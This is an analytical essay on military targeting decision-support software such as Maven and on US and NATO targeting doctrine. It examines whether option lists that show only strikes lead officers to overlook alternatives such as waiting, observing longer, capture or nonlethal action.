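# How Strike-Only Option Lists in Targeting Software Affect the Decision Whether to Strike

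## Which target, or whether to strike at all

A targeting decision support system is software that helps a military staff choose what to attack. It gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports, presents information, rankings or recommendations, and leaves the decision to a person. Militaries have used these systems since the 1970s, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts, and the early ones ran on complex decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three functions: describing (flagging a relevant report), predicting (forecasting where enemy troops will move) and prescribing (nominating a target or recommending a plan). Some systems perform only one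 of these functions, and some perform all three.

If every option that targeting software shows is a strike, meaning a lethal attack, the person in charge may spend the available minutes comparing targets and weapons without asking whether to strike at all. This worry differs from most criticism of these systems, which is about the software picking the wrong target or people trusting it too much.

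### From sensor data to an order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the usual steps in the US military's main targeting software. The system first merges many data feeds onto one map. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects in images, then find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and draw a box around each. Analysts check the labels. A boxed object becomes a nomination when a user picks it out as a possible target, though people can also nominate targets without help from software.

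Several steps separate a nomination from an attack. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes US Army exercises in which soldiers identify and locate candidate targets, keep only the lawful ones, rank those by priority, assign them to firing units and fire. A request to strike goes up the chain of command for approval. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, guns or launchers that could strike the target, and according to CSIS the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After a human approves, the software can send the target's details and the order to fire directly to an artillery unit (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Sensors then record the result.

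Each of these steps leaves something out. Blanchard and Bruun point out that ranking affects which potential targets a user sees and focuses on, and that designers intend the software to give a reduced picture of the battlefield. Some reduction is necessary. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. Omission is therefore a valid objection to a targeting system only if the system leaves out an entire category of things that matters.

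### Nine choices

Suppose a drone has been following three vehicles along a road: a pickup truck, a van and a flatbed lorry. The software has nominated all three as targets, classifying them as carrying weapons for an armed group. An officer selects each vehicle in turn and gets three ways of hitting it: a missile from the drone overhead, shells from an artillery battery, or a bomb from a jet ten minutes away. That makes nine options, each with a time to strike and an estimate of the harm to bystanders. All of these figures may be accurate.

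None of the nine is to keep watching the van, to have soldiers stop it at a checkpoint further along the road, or to leave it alone. These are non-strike alternatives, a term that covers any response to a nomination other than a lethal attack. They differ a good deal from one another:

- Waiting means holding fire until circumstances change, for instance until the truck has left the village. The officer may learn nothing new in the meantime.
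- Observing longer means committing the drone in order to learn something, such as who is driving or what is under the tarpaulin. It ties up an aircraft that other units want. Like waiting, it leaves a later strike possible and risks losing the vehicle.
- Capture needs soldiers who can reach the vehicle. It puts them in danger, and it can yield prisoners and documents that a strike would destroy.
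- Nonlethal action aims at an effect without killing anyone: jamming the driver's radio, firing a warning, blocking the road. (The checkpoint straddles two categories. Halting the van is nonlethal action, and detaining the driver is capture.)
- No action means letting the vehicle go and sending the drone elsewhere. Waiting keeps the case open, whereas this closes it.

The example is simplified, but people who study these systems imagine them similarly. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes an illustrative scenario in which an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and requests strike options. The software returns pairings of platforms and munitions, optimised to limit the risk to civilians and friendly forces. When the target prepares to move, the software presents a revised strike with a larger blast radius. The officers weigh the added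 danger to bystanders against the chance that the target escapes, so they consider not striking only as a possible failure.

### Why a reject button does not fill the gap

One reply is that the officer can always refuse. The usual definition of a decision support system includes refusal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a description of these systems as algorithms that can suggest solutions for a human expert to accept or reject. Probasco reports that US Army leaders want firing units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". That is one every 3.6 seconds, though many people would share the work. Admiral Brad Cooper promised in March 2026 that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot", a statement Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote at the head of their paper.

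Rejecting options can stop a bad strike, but it doesn't select an alternative. If the officer rejects all nine strikes, the van keeps moving and the drone gets its next task unless somebody gives a further order. This happens even if the officer rejected the strikes only because a checkpoint seemed better. To get the van stopped, the officer has to think of the checkpoint unprompted, find out which unit is manning it and reach that unit in time. At best, a reject button adds a tenth option, "none of these", without the timings and damage estimates provided for the nine strikes.

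The option set is the options that a system or another person presents, here the nine strikes. The consideration set is the options that the decision-maker thinks about before choosing. It can be smaller than the option set. For example, an officer who trusts only the drone's missile is choosing among three strikes. It can also be larger, because an officer who commanded that checkpoint last month will probably remember it whatever the software displays. The worry is that some officers will consider nothing outside the option set.

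### The triage trap

Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, makes the most direct argument that software can shape a decision in this way. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, published the essay in January 2026 on the national security site War on the Rocks. In a "triage trap," software determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any of them. Talbert argues that military doctrine's rules about who may decide and how commanders delegate assume that the commander can see the alternatives. Talbert mainly blames institutions, arguing that an army that rewards speed and punishes hesitation will narrow its commanders' choices, and that the software speeds up the narrowing.

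Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, which means giving a machine's recommendation more weight than its accuracy deserves. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other possibilities and is left only to approve what is on the screen.

The line is less sharp than Talbert draws it. Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on bad guidance, and errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who never thinks of the checkpoint because the software never listed it looks rather like the second case. But the two problems still differ in the role accuracy plays. An error of omission happens because the machine missed something it was supposed to catch.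 In the nine-choice example, the machine has missed nothing, the vehicles are correctly labeled, and the weapons would hit them. Better calibrated trust would not help the officer, because every entry on the list deserves to be trusted. Neither would more accurate software or a fourth vehicle on the screen.

Talbert's own cases only partly support the argument. The first is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly generated lists of people to strike, with operators spending little time on each. Talbert describes the reporting as contested and says that the argument does not depend on it. Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected confidence levels human commanders had accepted. The second case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where Patriot missile crews trusted automated threat classifications over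 contradicting human observations, which contributed to two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Talbert concedes that the alternatives were visible, so this is a case of automation bias. In the third case, a training exercise, software monitoring a hotel's cameras ranked one feed low and lost track of a man leaving by a side door, until an analyst rewound the footage. The software hid a person who needed to be found, not an alternative to striking.

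So the essay describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure it. Much the same is true of National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* (2026), a second expert opinion in Talbert's favour, which classifies military AI by level of autonomy. For "advisory" systems, which prioritise options, it lists a narrower decision space and framing effects that shape perception before deliberation begins.

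Talbert also focuses mostly on missing targets and hypotheses, and mentions non-strike options only briefly. The typical triage trap ends with a single highlighted building, but the officer with nine choices has a full screen and might reasonably feel well supplied with options.

### Three premises

The worry about strike-only lists depends on three claims, and each calls for a different sort of evidence.

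- **Premise A:** the screen holds only strike options.
- **Premise B:** people seldom add options that the screen does not show.
- **Premise C:** decision-makers would have chosen some of the missing options, and the results would have been better.

Whether Premise A is true depends on the particular software, since nothing about the technology makes it true. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision support can give users a wider range of options than they would otherwise have had. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give examples of what one of these systems might generate for different users. An officer in charge of an army corps's artillery and missiles would get likely threats, priorities for engagement and the units best able to engage. A commander responsible for a whole region would get unusual enemy behaviour, the risks it poses and suggestions to "mitigate or deter". The second list leaves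 room for responses other than a strike. Official descriptions are often too vague to show whether a system offers such responses. The US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (June 2026) promises commanders "clearly presented options" within seconds and adds that the software does not itself select or strike targets. The announcement does not indicate whether holding fire is one of the options.

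Premise B is about psychology. If experienced officers routinely think of the checkpoint for themselves, a strike-only list does little harm however narrow it is.

Premise C makes two claims, one about what an officer would choose and one about whether that choice would lead to a better outcome, and the first can be true when the second is false. An officer might choose to watch the van for another hour, lose it in traffic, and learn the next day that its cargo had killed people. Premise C is also the hardest premise to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the officer had chosen differently.

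The list makes a decision worse only when all three premises hold, so their rates multiply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 90% of strike decisions start from a strike-only screen, in 20% of those the officer fails to think of a suitable alternative, and in 10% of those the officer would have chosen it and done better. Then the list has made 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.8% of decisions worse, or 18 in every thousand. That would be easy to miss in any single headquarters, but it would affect many strikes in a war like the one in Iran, where the United States hit more than a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. If any of the three rates is close to zero, the list rarely makes a decision worse.

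### Perhaps someone else already decided

The simplest objection is that the officer at the screen was never meant to decide whether to strike, because someone else had already decided that. On this view, a strike-only list is harmless because it leaves out only a choice that was not the officer's to make.

Standard descriptions of the software fit this reading. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that decision support systems may propose options for achieving a goal. That goal comes from outside the software and determines what counts as an option. If the goal is to destroy the van, only strikes qualify, but the checkpoint also qualifies if the goal is to keep the weapons out of the next town. Zhou and Greipl, writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2024, describe the software as helping people decide who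 or what to attack, and where, when and how. When they do discuss "whether", they ask whether the law permits an attack, which is a narrower question than whether attacking is the best thing to do.

The objection is strong for strikes planned days ahead. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases (setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result) and note that a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the American cycle for planned air strikes, which begins with objectives and guidance 72 hours before the mission. Staff develop and nominate targets between 60 and 36 hours before the mission, then lock the list. By the time a planner chooses a bomb, 24 hours before the mission, others have already decided to strike. That decision can still change, because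 new information sometimes moves a target onto the no-strike list.

The three vehicles on the road are a harder case for the objection. Unanticipated targets go through a separate, faster process called dynamic targeting. A commander may well have ruled in advance that forces may attack vehicles carrying weapons for this group, but could not have known that the van would be approaching a friendly checkpoint when the drone found it. Making the decision earlier also doesn't necessarily take it away from the software. Blanchard and Bruun report that militaries already appear to use these systems to nominate and prioritise targets, while using them to set overall goals is still mostly an aspiration. The objection's success therefore depends on what options the screens offer at each stage and whether doctrine requires anyone to consider alternatives to a strike. Published documents on the systems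 and on doctrine are relevant to both questions.

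## What public demonstrations show on the screen

The best public evidence on Premise A, the claim that the screen holds only strike options, comes from about two minutes of a conference talk. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the talk in March 2026 at an event run by Palantir, which builds the US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Stanley used the system to go through the steps from detecting a vehicle to destroying it. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial page about the talk, has a transcript and a caption for each screen.

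### One vehicle, seven steps

1. Detection. Computer-vision software had drawn boxes around vehicles in aerial video. The user could switch data feeds on or off, select a vehicle, or ignore them all.
2. Nomination. A right-click on one vehicle opened a menu containing "Nominate to board". The user could click it or close the menu.
3. Target board. The vehicle became a card on a board with seven columns: deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending BDA (battle damage assessment) and complete. Cards travel from left to right, and the user could send this one on for pairing with a weapon.
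4. Asset recommendation. The software ranked the units that could attack the vehicle. The user could change the weight of five criteria: time to target, distance, fuel, munitions and "AGM match".
5. Course of action. Stanley used this term for the match between a unit and the target, whereas in doctrine it means a whole plan for reaching an objective. The user could choose among several matches. The top one was a Stryker armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun and 750 rounds, and its time to target was 4 minutes 23 seconds.
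6. Execution. The user could go ahead with the attack. For some users, according to Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, the software first sends the target to an officer for approval.
7. Assessment. A panel listed the vehicle as destroyed and collateral damage as absent, both at ">95%". The captions mention no choice at this step. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven can turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes.

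In the first two steps, a user can ignore most of the vehicles in a drone's view without having to reject any of them. After a vehicle is nominated, leaving it alone takes a deliberate act, and the captions list no column or button for that. Of the two columns with "pending" in their titles, one is for targets that still need a weapon and the other is for targets that forces have already attacked. An officer could presumably leave a card in "pending pairing" while a drone kept watching the vehicle, but the next shift couldn't tell from the card whether the officer had chosen to wait or had never got round to assigning a weapon.

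The ranking criteria are also suited only to comparing strikes. Holding fire uses no munitions and never reaches the target, so its score would be either perfect or meaningless. To compare a strike with a checkpoint, an officer would need other criteria, such as the chance that the van escapes, the danger to the soldiers who stop it, or the value of a prisoner. The five criteria don't include risk to bystanders either, though the software may handle it elsewhere.

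"AGM" probably stands for attack guidance matrix, the US Army's name for a table that sets out beforehand which kinds of target to attack, when and how. If so, the software starts from a commander's earlier decision to attack targets of this kind. That would support the objection that somebody else has already decided whether to strike.

Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, that parts of the software can run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. An officer using such a system might see only one strike to approve, without even a choice of weapon, whereas the officer in the nine-choice example had several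 strikes to compare.

### Thirteen thousand targets

In May 2026, Stanley told a congressional subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. Maven by then had more than 50,000 users. According to Klare, the White House gave a similar count for the first 38 days of the war. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, although US officials have said that American forces also hit a primary school in Minab on the first day.

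These figures are counts of targets, not of how often an officer chose from a ranked list of weapons like the one in Stanley's talk. The White House total includes 1,450 industrial targets. Factories stay in place, so planners could have chosen many of them well in advance. The worry about strike-only lists applies more to mobile targets like the van, and neither source counts fixed and mobile targets separately.

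The pace also matters. The US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour came out of exercises in which 20 soldiers did the work, and Baker calculates that each soldier would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer might well compare nine strikes in that time, because the software has already calculated the distances and timings. Finding out who is manning a checkpoint, and whether they can stop a van, would probably take longer.

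### Three ways to attack a tank

Palantir published an earlier demonstration in 2023, a video of its product AIP for Defense. In the video, the user types questions and orders to a large language model, as in ChatGPT. CSIS describes the workflow as a notional illustration of capabilities that Palantir was planning at the time.

The user in the video monitors eastern Europe and gets an alert that military equipment is gathering in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces. According to AI News, the user first asks which enemy units are in the region, and the software estimates a likely formation. The user next requests new imagery with a resolution of one metre or better. A Reaper drone flies over and finds a T-80 tank. The user then asks for three courses of action "to target this enemy equipment".

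VICE's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* reports that the software returns three options: an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery, and ground troops with Javelin anti-tank missiles. The user sends all three up the chain of command. Each would put different people at risk, but all three are attacks on the tank. The user also arranges to jam enemy communications, which Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* reports too. Palantir's designers had therefore given the software a way to arrange a nonlethal measure, but jamming was not one of the three options.

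This is weaker evidence for Premise A than it first appears, because the user asked for ways "to target" the equipment, and three attacks are a reasonable answer to that. The user had ruled out leaving the tank alone, perhaps without noticing, before the software produced any options. VICE paraphrases the request as asking what to do about the tank, but the wording it quotes from the video is about targeting. We do not know what the software would have returned for a broader request.

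The user had also sent a drone to look before asking about attacks, and had requested this without seeing observation on any list of options. But this was a first look, to find out what was in the field. When the screen showed the three attacks, it did not list another hour of watching as an alternative to compare with them.

A demonstration by a different company suggests that the options offered depend heavily on the request. Thompson (2026), in *Integrated AI*, describes how a user in early 2023 asked Donovan, an assistant made by Scale AI, about unusual ship movements in the Taiwan Strait. Donovan generated three courses of action. Thompson names two, a flyby by a patrol aircraft and the deployment of an underwater asset, and neither is an attack. The same kind of software can evidently list options other than strikes if the user asks about surveillance.

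This explanation fits Stanley's demonstration of Maven less well, because Stanley typed no request. Stanley instead clicked "Nominate to board", a button that the designers had worded and connected to a board whose later columns all concern an attack. A user who only wanted other people to watch the van would apparently have had to click the same button or tell them some other way.

### An invented case and a disputed one

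The scenario in the IAPS memo by Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways closely resembles Palantir's video. In both, an analyst asks for strike options and the system provides them. Because the memo presents it as an illustrative use case, the scenario is some evidence of what two policy researchers consider typical, but not of what a real system displays.

In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software shapes the decision before a human is involved, which is close to the worry about strike-only lists. They recommend making a specific person accountable for each engagement, having people review every software-generated target, funding research on reliability, and setting standards for purchasing and training. These measures could catch a misidentified van, but none would add a non-strike option, such as the checkpoint, to the list. A conscientious reviewer could still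 approve nine accurate strike options without seeing an alternative.

The Israeli system Lavender reportedly generated lists of people to strike in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

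The disagreement is about how carefully people checked that a name belonged to a militant. Neither account includes much detail about what an operator could do with a confirmed name besides passing it on for attack, so the Lavender case can't settle Premise A, whichever account is right. This problem is common with systems in use. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that it is hard for anyone without privileged access to identify the exact role such software played in a particular use of force.

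### The list as a design choice

The Pentagon is already extending Maven to work unrelated to choosing weapons. In September 2026 Stanley described plans to add force readiness, supply chains and budgets to it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The war with Iran had exposed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe what two further tools might do. The first would keep artillery units supplied with ammunition, which runs out sooner when they fire faster. It would forecast demand from the planned targets, track each unit's stocks, and keep a draft order ready for a commander to review. It would then plan delivery routes much as FedEx or Amazon does. The second tool would speed up the 72-hour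 cycle for planned air missions by helping staff match weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers to targets.

Both tools are proposals. The second also plans strikes, so only the resupply tool supports the idea that this software can serve other purposes. That tool wouldn't help the officer watching the van, but it suggests that strike-only lists come from what designers and commanders asked for. Software that can rank supply routes by time and risk could presumably rank ways of stopping a vehicle by the same criteria.

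A closer example comes from a NATO event in November 2025, which Thompson describes based on a Palantir blog post. A Maven user could mark an area, specify what to look for and how urgently, and send the request to drone software from the German company Quantum Systems. That software planned the flight, and the drones sent live video back to Maven. Users therefore had a separate function for "observe longer", but the request applied to an area on a map, and Thompson does not describe it as an option for a target already on the board.

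Adding a non-strike entry to the board might take little programming. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that users of these systems can redesign workflows to suit the commander and the situation. They expect data to be the main obstacle to their own two tools, because units keep much of the necessary information in their own spreadsheets and slides. The same problem would probably affect non-strike alternatives. To list the checkpoint beside the nine strikes with a time and a risk estimate, Maven would need data on where it is, who is manning it, and whether they have the means to stop a van. Commanders have had strong reasons to connect artillery units to the system, but perhaps less reason to connect checkpoints.

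### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration at a company's own conference is partly a sales pitch, and showing a card that doesn't move for an hour would not help sell the product. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who called Stanley's video an "extended Palantir commercial" and said it did not cover everything Maven does. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about Maven, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions to the Pentagon.

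Classified versions may therefore have a hold button, a column for targets under observation, or a menu of reasons for rejecting a strike. Flecto's captions include none of these, but they cover only a handful of screens. The public demonstrations support Premise A for the options that appeared after nomination on screens that Palantir and the Pentagon chose to publish, but they are weak evidence about what an officer saw during the war with Iran.

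Users may also see different screens. NATO has its own version of Maven, which gained more than 50 applications in 2025 and reached full operational capability in June 2026, according to Janes. Baker, who pieced together an account of the American system from product demonstrations and instructional material, writes that the columns on the board represent different decision processes and rules of engagement. If units can arrange their own boards, only some headquarters may have a column for continued observation.

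A recording of a screen also leaves out the conversation around it. An officer can ask an intelligence analyst whether the van is worth following, or phone the unit at the checkpoint, without touching the software. In Palantir's 2023 video, the three attack options go up the chain of command, and a real commander could ask for a fourth that wasn't an attack. Whether staffs have that conversation depends partly on whether doctrine calls for it.

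## What targeting doctrine says about nonlethal options and multiple plans

Doctrine is the official written guidance on how forces plan and fight. American and NATO targeting doctrine both allow responses other than a strike, and staffs are supposed to consider them before anyone picks a weapon. The main American text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A new edition replaced it in September 2024, so some details may have changed, but readers need a military access card to open current publications online, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*.

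### A target is something to consider

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for "possible engagement or action". Targeting means ranking targets and matching "the appropriate response" to each. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or nonlethal capability to create a physical or psychological effect. The United States entered a formal reservation to this definition because its own is narrower.

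The van in the nine-choice example is a target under either definition, so calling it one doesn't settle whether to attack it. A staff could nominate the van, then send it to the checkpoint, and still follow doctrine.

### Where the checkpoint should come in

The joint targeting cycle has six phases, which can overlap:

1. Objectives and guidance. The commander sets out what the operation is for, which targets matter most and which actions against them are allowed.
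2. Target development. Analysts study how the enemy's systems fit together, then nominate targets.
3. Capabilities analysis. The staff match lethal or nonlethal means to the effect that the commander wants.
4. Decision and force assignment. The commander approves, rejects or amends the target list, and units get their tasks.
5. Mission planning and execution.
6. Assessment of the results.

The checkpoint should come up in phase 3, which has four steps. For the van, analysts would first work out what could stop it delivering weapons: damage to the engine, loss of the driver, or a blocked road. They would then match each of these with a capability, perhaps a missile for the engine and soldiers for the driver. Next they would drop any pairing that isn't feasible, for instance because they lack authority to use lethal force in that country. Last, they would estimate the consequences of the remaining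 pairings, including harm to bystanders and diplomatic trouble. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners not to "arbitrarily exclude any capability" that could create the desired effect, and not to reserve nonlethal means for cases where the rules forbid lethal ones.

These instructions cover jamming, roadblocks and probably capture. They don't cover waiting or taking no action, since neither is a capability that a planner can match to a weakness. Those choices have to be made at other points, such as when an analyst leaves the van off the list in phase 2 or the commander removes it in phase 4. In phase 4, commanders are also supposed to consider how much intelligence an attack would gain or lose, which is sometimes a reason to keep watching.

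In the publication's own case study, however, nonlethal means supported a strike instead of replacing it. In Afghanistan in September 2003, an American-led task force picked a target for a lethal strike. Teams then used radio broadcasts and posters to keep civilians out of the area, an AC-130 gunship killed eight people, and other teams followed with aid packages and medical help. The nonlethal work may well have saved lives, but the task force had already chosen the strike. A planner who copied this example would learn to use nonlethal means alongside an attack without asking whether something else could replace it.

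### Nine pairings, perhaps one plan

Doctrine also requires variety among courses of action, meaning whole plans. Planners in the Sri Lanka Navy check that each course is suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete, and American joint planners use nearly the same list. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) defines four of these tests. A suitable course can accomplish the objective, and a feasible one can do so with the time, space and resources available. An acceptable course balances cost and risk against the advantage gained, and a distinguishable one differs significantly from the others.

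The nine strikes probably fail the last test. Each destroys a vehicle on the road from a distance, and they differ only in the vehicle targeted and the weapon used. A staff officer who presented them as nine courses of action would likely be told that they were one course with nine variations. Stopping the van at the checkpoint would be a second course, and following it to where it delivers the weapons would be a third.

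The number of distinct courses among the nine options depends on how finely one sorts them. A missile that arrives now and a bomb that arrives in ten minutes carry different risks, and hitting the pickup truck may have quite different consequences from hitting the van. So it would be reasonable to count two or three courses, but hard to count all nine options as separate ones.

However, the test doesn't guarantee a non-strike alternative. Three attacks, such as a frontal assault, an infiltration and an air strike, can differ enough from one another to pass. The suitability test can even rule out the checkpoint if the mission is to destroy the van, because stopping the van wouldn't accomplish that.

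The rule also applies mostly to larger plans. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning manual, *Joint Planning*, added a requirement for multiple feasible options for combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations across a whole region. The officer watching the van has no comparable duty to prepare three different plans. Maven's demonstration uses "course of action" more loosely, which may make a list of strikes appear to meet the manual's standard even though nobody has checked it against that standard.

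### From days to minutes

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance. Some are scheduled for a particular time. Others are on call, meaning planners have prepared an action but are waiting to locate the target. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or become available during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. Its six steps all normally fall within phase 5 of the larger cycle.

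| Step | What the staff do | Ways to avoid a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect something and judge whether it could be a target | Discard it, put it on the no-strike list, pass it to deliberate targeting or keep looking |
| Fix | Confirm its identity and location, and estimate the time available | Decide that it isn't a target |
| Track | Watch it and update the time available | Keep watching, for as long as the sensors are free |
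| Target | Check it against the law and the commander's guidance, compare ways to engage it and choose one | Find that it fails the checks, or choose a nonlethal means |
| Engage | Order the action and carry it out | Call it off if circumstances change |
| Assess | Estimate the result | Recommend no further attack |

The early steps include explicit ways to leave the process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a decision to engage "in some manner" by the "target" step, which is expected to produce an approved engagement. The steps can run in parallel or repeat, so the staff may go back to watching, but somebody has to propose it. Maven's public demonstration was much the same, with easy ways to leave the process only before nomination.

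A non-strike alternative can drop out at several points between deliberate and dynamic targeting. The staff might pass the van to deliberate targeting for a full search of lethal and nonlethal means, but the van would be gone before the search ended. If they keep it in the dynamic process, they match it to whatever is available then, and if the software doesn't list a checkpoint, there appears to be none.

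An armed drone shortens the process further. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may be able to complete all six steps, with much less coordination and approval. This is an advantage against a missile launcher about to fire, but fewer people see the case, and one of those left out might have known about the checkpoint.

The assessment step may also favour strikes. Crews can often see within moments whether a missile hit, whereas the effects of influencing people or disrupting a network can take days, weeks or months to appear. The checkpoint is an exception, since it is immediately clear whether the van has stopped.

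### Tools between presence and lethal force

American and NATO planners use the term "intermediate force capabilities" for tools that fall between a visible military presence and lethal force. These include loudspeakers that carry a warning over long distances, dazzling lasers, and devices that stall an engine with microwaves. The Pentagon has an office for developing them, and NATO research groups have studied what they could add to military operations. A device that stalled the van's engine could stop the delivery without killing the driver.

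However, a force that owns such a device may still not consider using it. In *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects*, Salas (2017) argued that targeting methods built around physical effects, such as bombing a building, hadn't caught up with what forces could now do. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* proposes keeping the six phases but renaming some of them, with "target development" becoming "entity development" and "targeting guidance" becoming "engagement guidance".

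The new names might help a little, because "entity" doesn't suggest an attack the way "target" does. But they wouldn't supply the numbers needed to rank the options. Planners have detailed models for munitions that account for factors such as the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. Predicting whether a frightened driver will obey a loudspeaker is harder. Even a good estimate would probably look vague next to one for a missile, and an officer in a hurry may prefer the option with the more precise number.

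### Three hundred answers to one problem

If staffs lack time to think of alternatives, software that writes courses of action might solve the problem. Such software is now fast enough, but there is much less evidence that it produces varied options.

Goecks and Waytowich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, had the language model GPT-4 Turbo plan a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The mission was to cross a river, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective. The model produced plans within seconds, and on average the text-only version outscored earlier AI systems that needed long training. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, although its plans led to more friendly losses.

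The model's standing instructions required each course to differ significantly from the others and every unit to be commanded either to move to a place and fight any enemy on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit. Neither command lets a unit hold its position and watch. The scoring gave ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, so an army that waited on its own side of the river would have scored zero at best. The human expert had the same two commands, so the narrow range of options came from the experiment's design and is weak evidence of what a language model could propose.

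Goecks and Waytowich infer from the variation in scores, in a game with little randomness, that the courses of action were diverse. The variation shows that some plans worked better than others, but not that they differed in kind, since two frontal attacks over different bridges could get very different scores. The test prompt also asked for a single course of action, so the model had no other course in the same answer to distinguish it from.

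The US Air Force ran larger experiments, called DASH, in 2025. The second, in July, tested tools for a function called "match effectors". The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) defines this as finding the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The function narrows the broad search of phase 3 to weapons, so a tool could produce 300 excellent solutions to a problem without including a nonlethal option such as a checkpoint.

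Accounts of the quality of the software's plans differ. The Department of War said the software was about as accurate as people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general who said that the tools generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff generated three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the machine plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Checking 300 plans for such errors would use up much of the time saved, and possibly time that somebody could have used to think of a different kind of plan.

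The third experiment, in September 2025, used more varied problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that they included investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, protecting a disabled Navy ship and rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, as well as planning an air strike. So the same sort of tool can plan something other than a strike when the problem requires it, as Scale AI's Donovan did.

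The best tool in that experiment produced viable courses of action 97% of the time, against 48% for the human planners, who took about 19 minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and the company behind the best tool cleaned up all the briefing data beforehand. Further tests followed in 2026, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) again reports faster decisions.

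None of the published DASH results for 2025 counts how many courses of action differed in kind. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the officer leading the work illustrates variety with a bomber that can attack from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft. Those differences could matter enormously to the crew, but they are all differences between ways of attacking. A better test would have experienced planners sort the machine's courses into groups that differ in kind, then do the same with courses from a human staff. A commander would have more choice about whether to strike with three human plans in three different groups than with 300 machine plans in the same group.

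### Who decides "whether"

Doctrine partly supports the reply that planners decide whether to strike and the targeting cell, the staff at the screen, decides only which target and weapon. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the dynamic steps as a way to confirm earlier decisions and sometimes to change or cancel them. If planners compared several ways of closing a bridge and chose to bomb it, and nothing relevant has happened since, very little is lost when the screen lists only bombs, and a fresh debate about jamming would waste the cell's time.

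The reply fails for the van. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that targets of opportunity require quick decisions on "whether and how to engage", so deciding whether to engage is part of the fast process. General permission to attack such vehicles doesn't establish that attacking this one is better than stopping it half a mile down the road.

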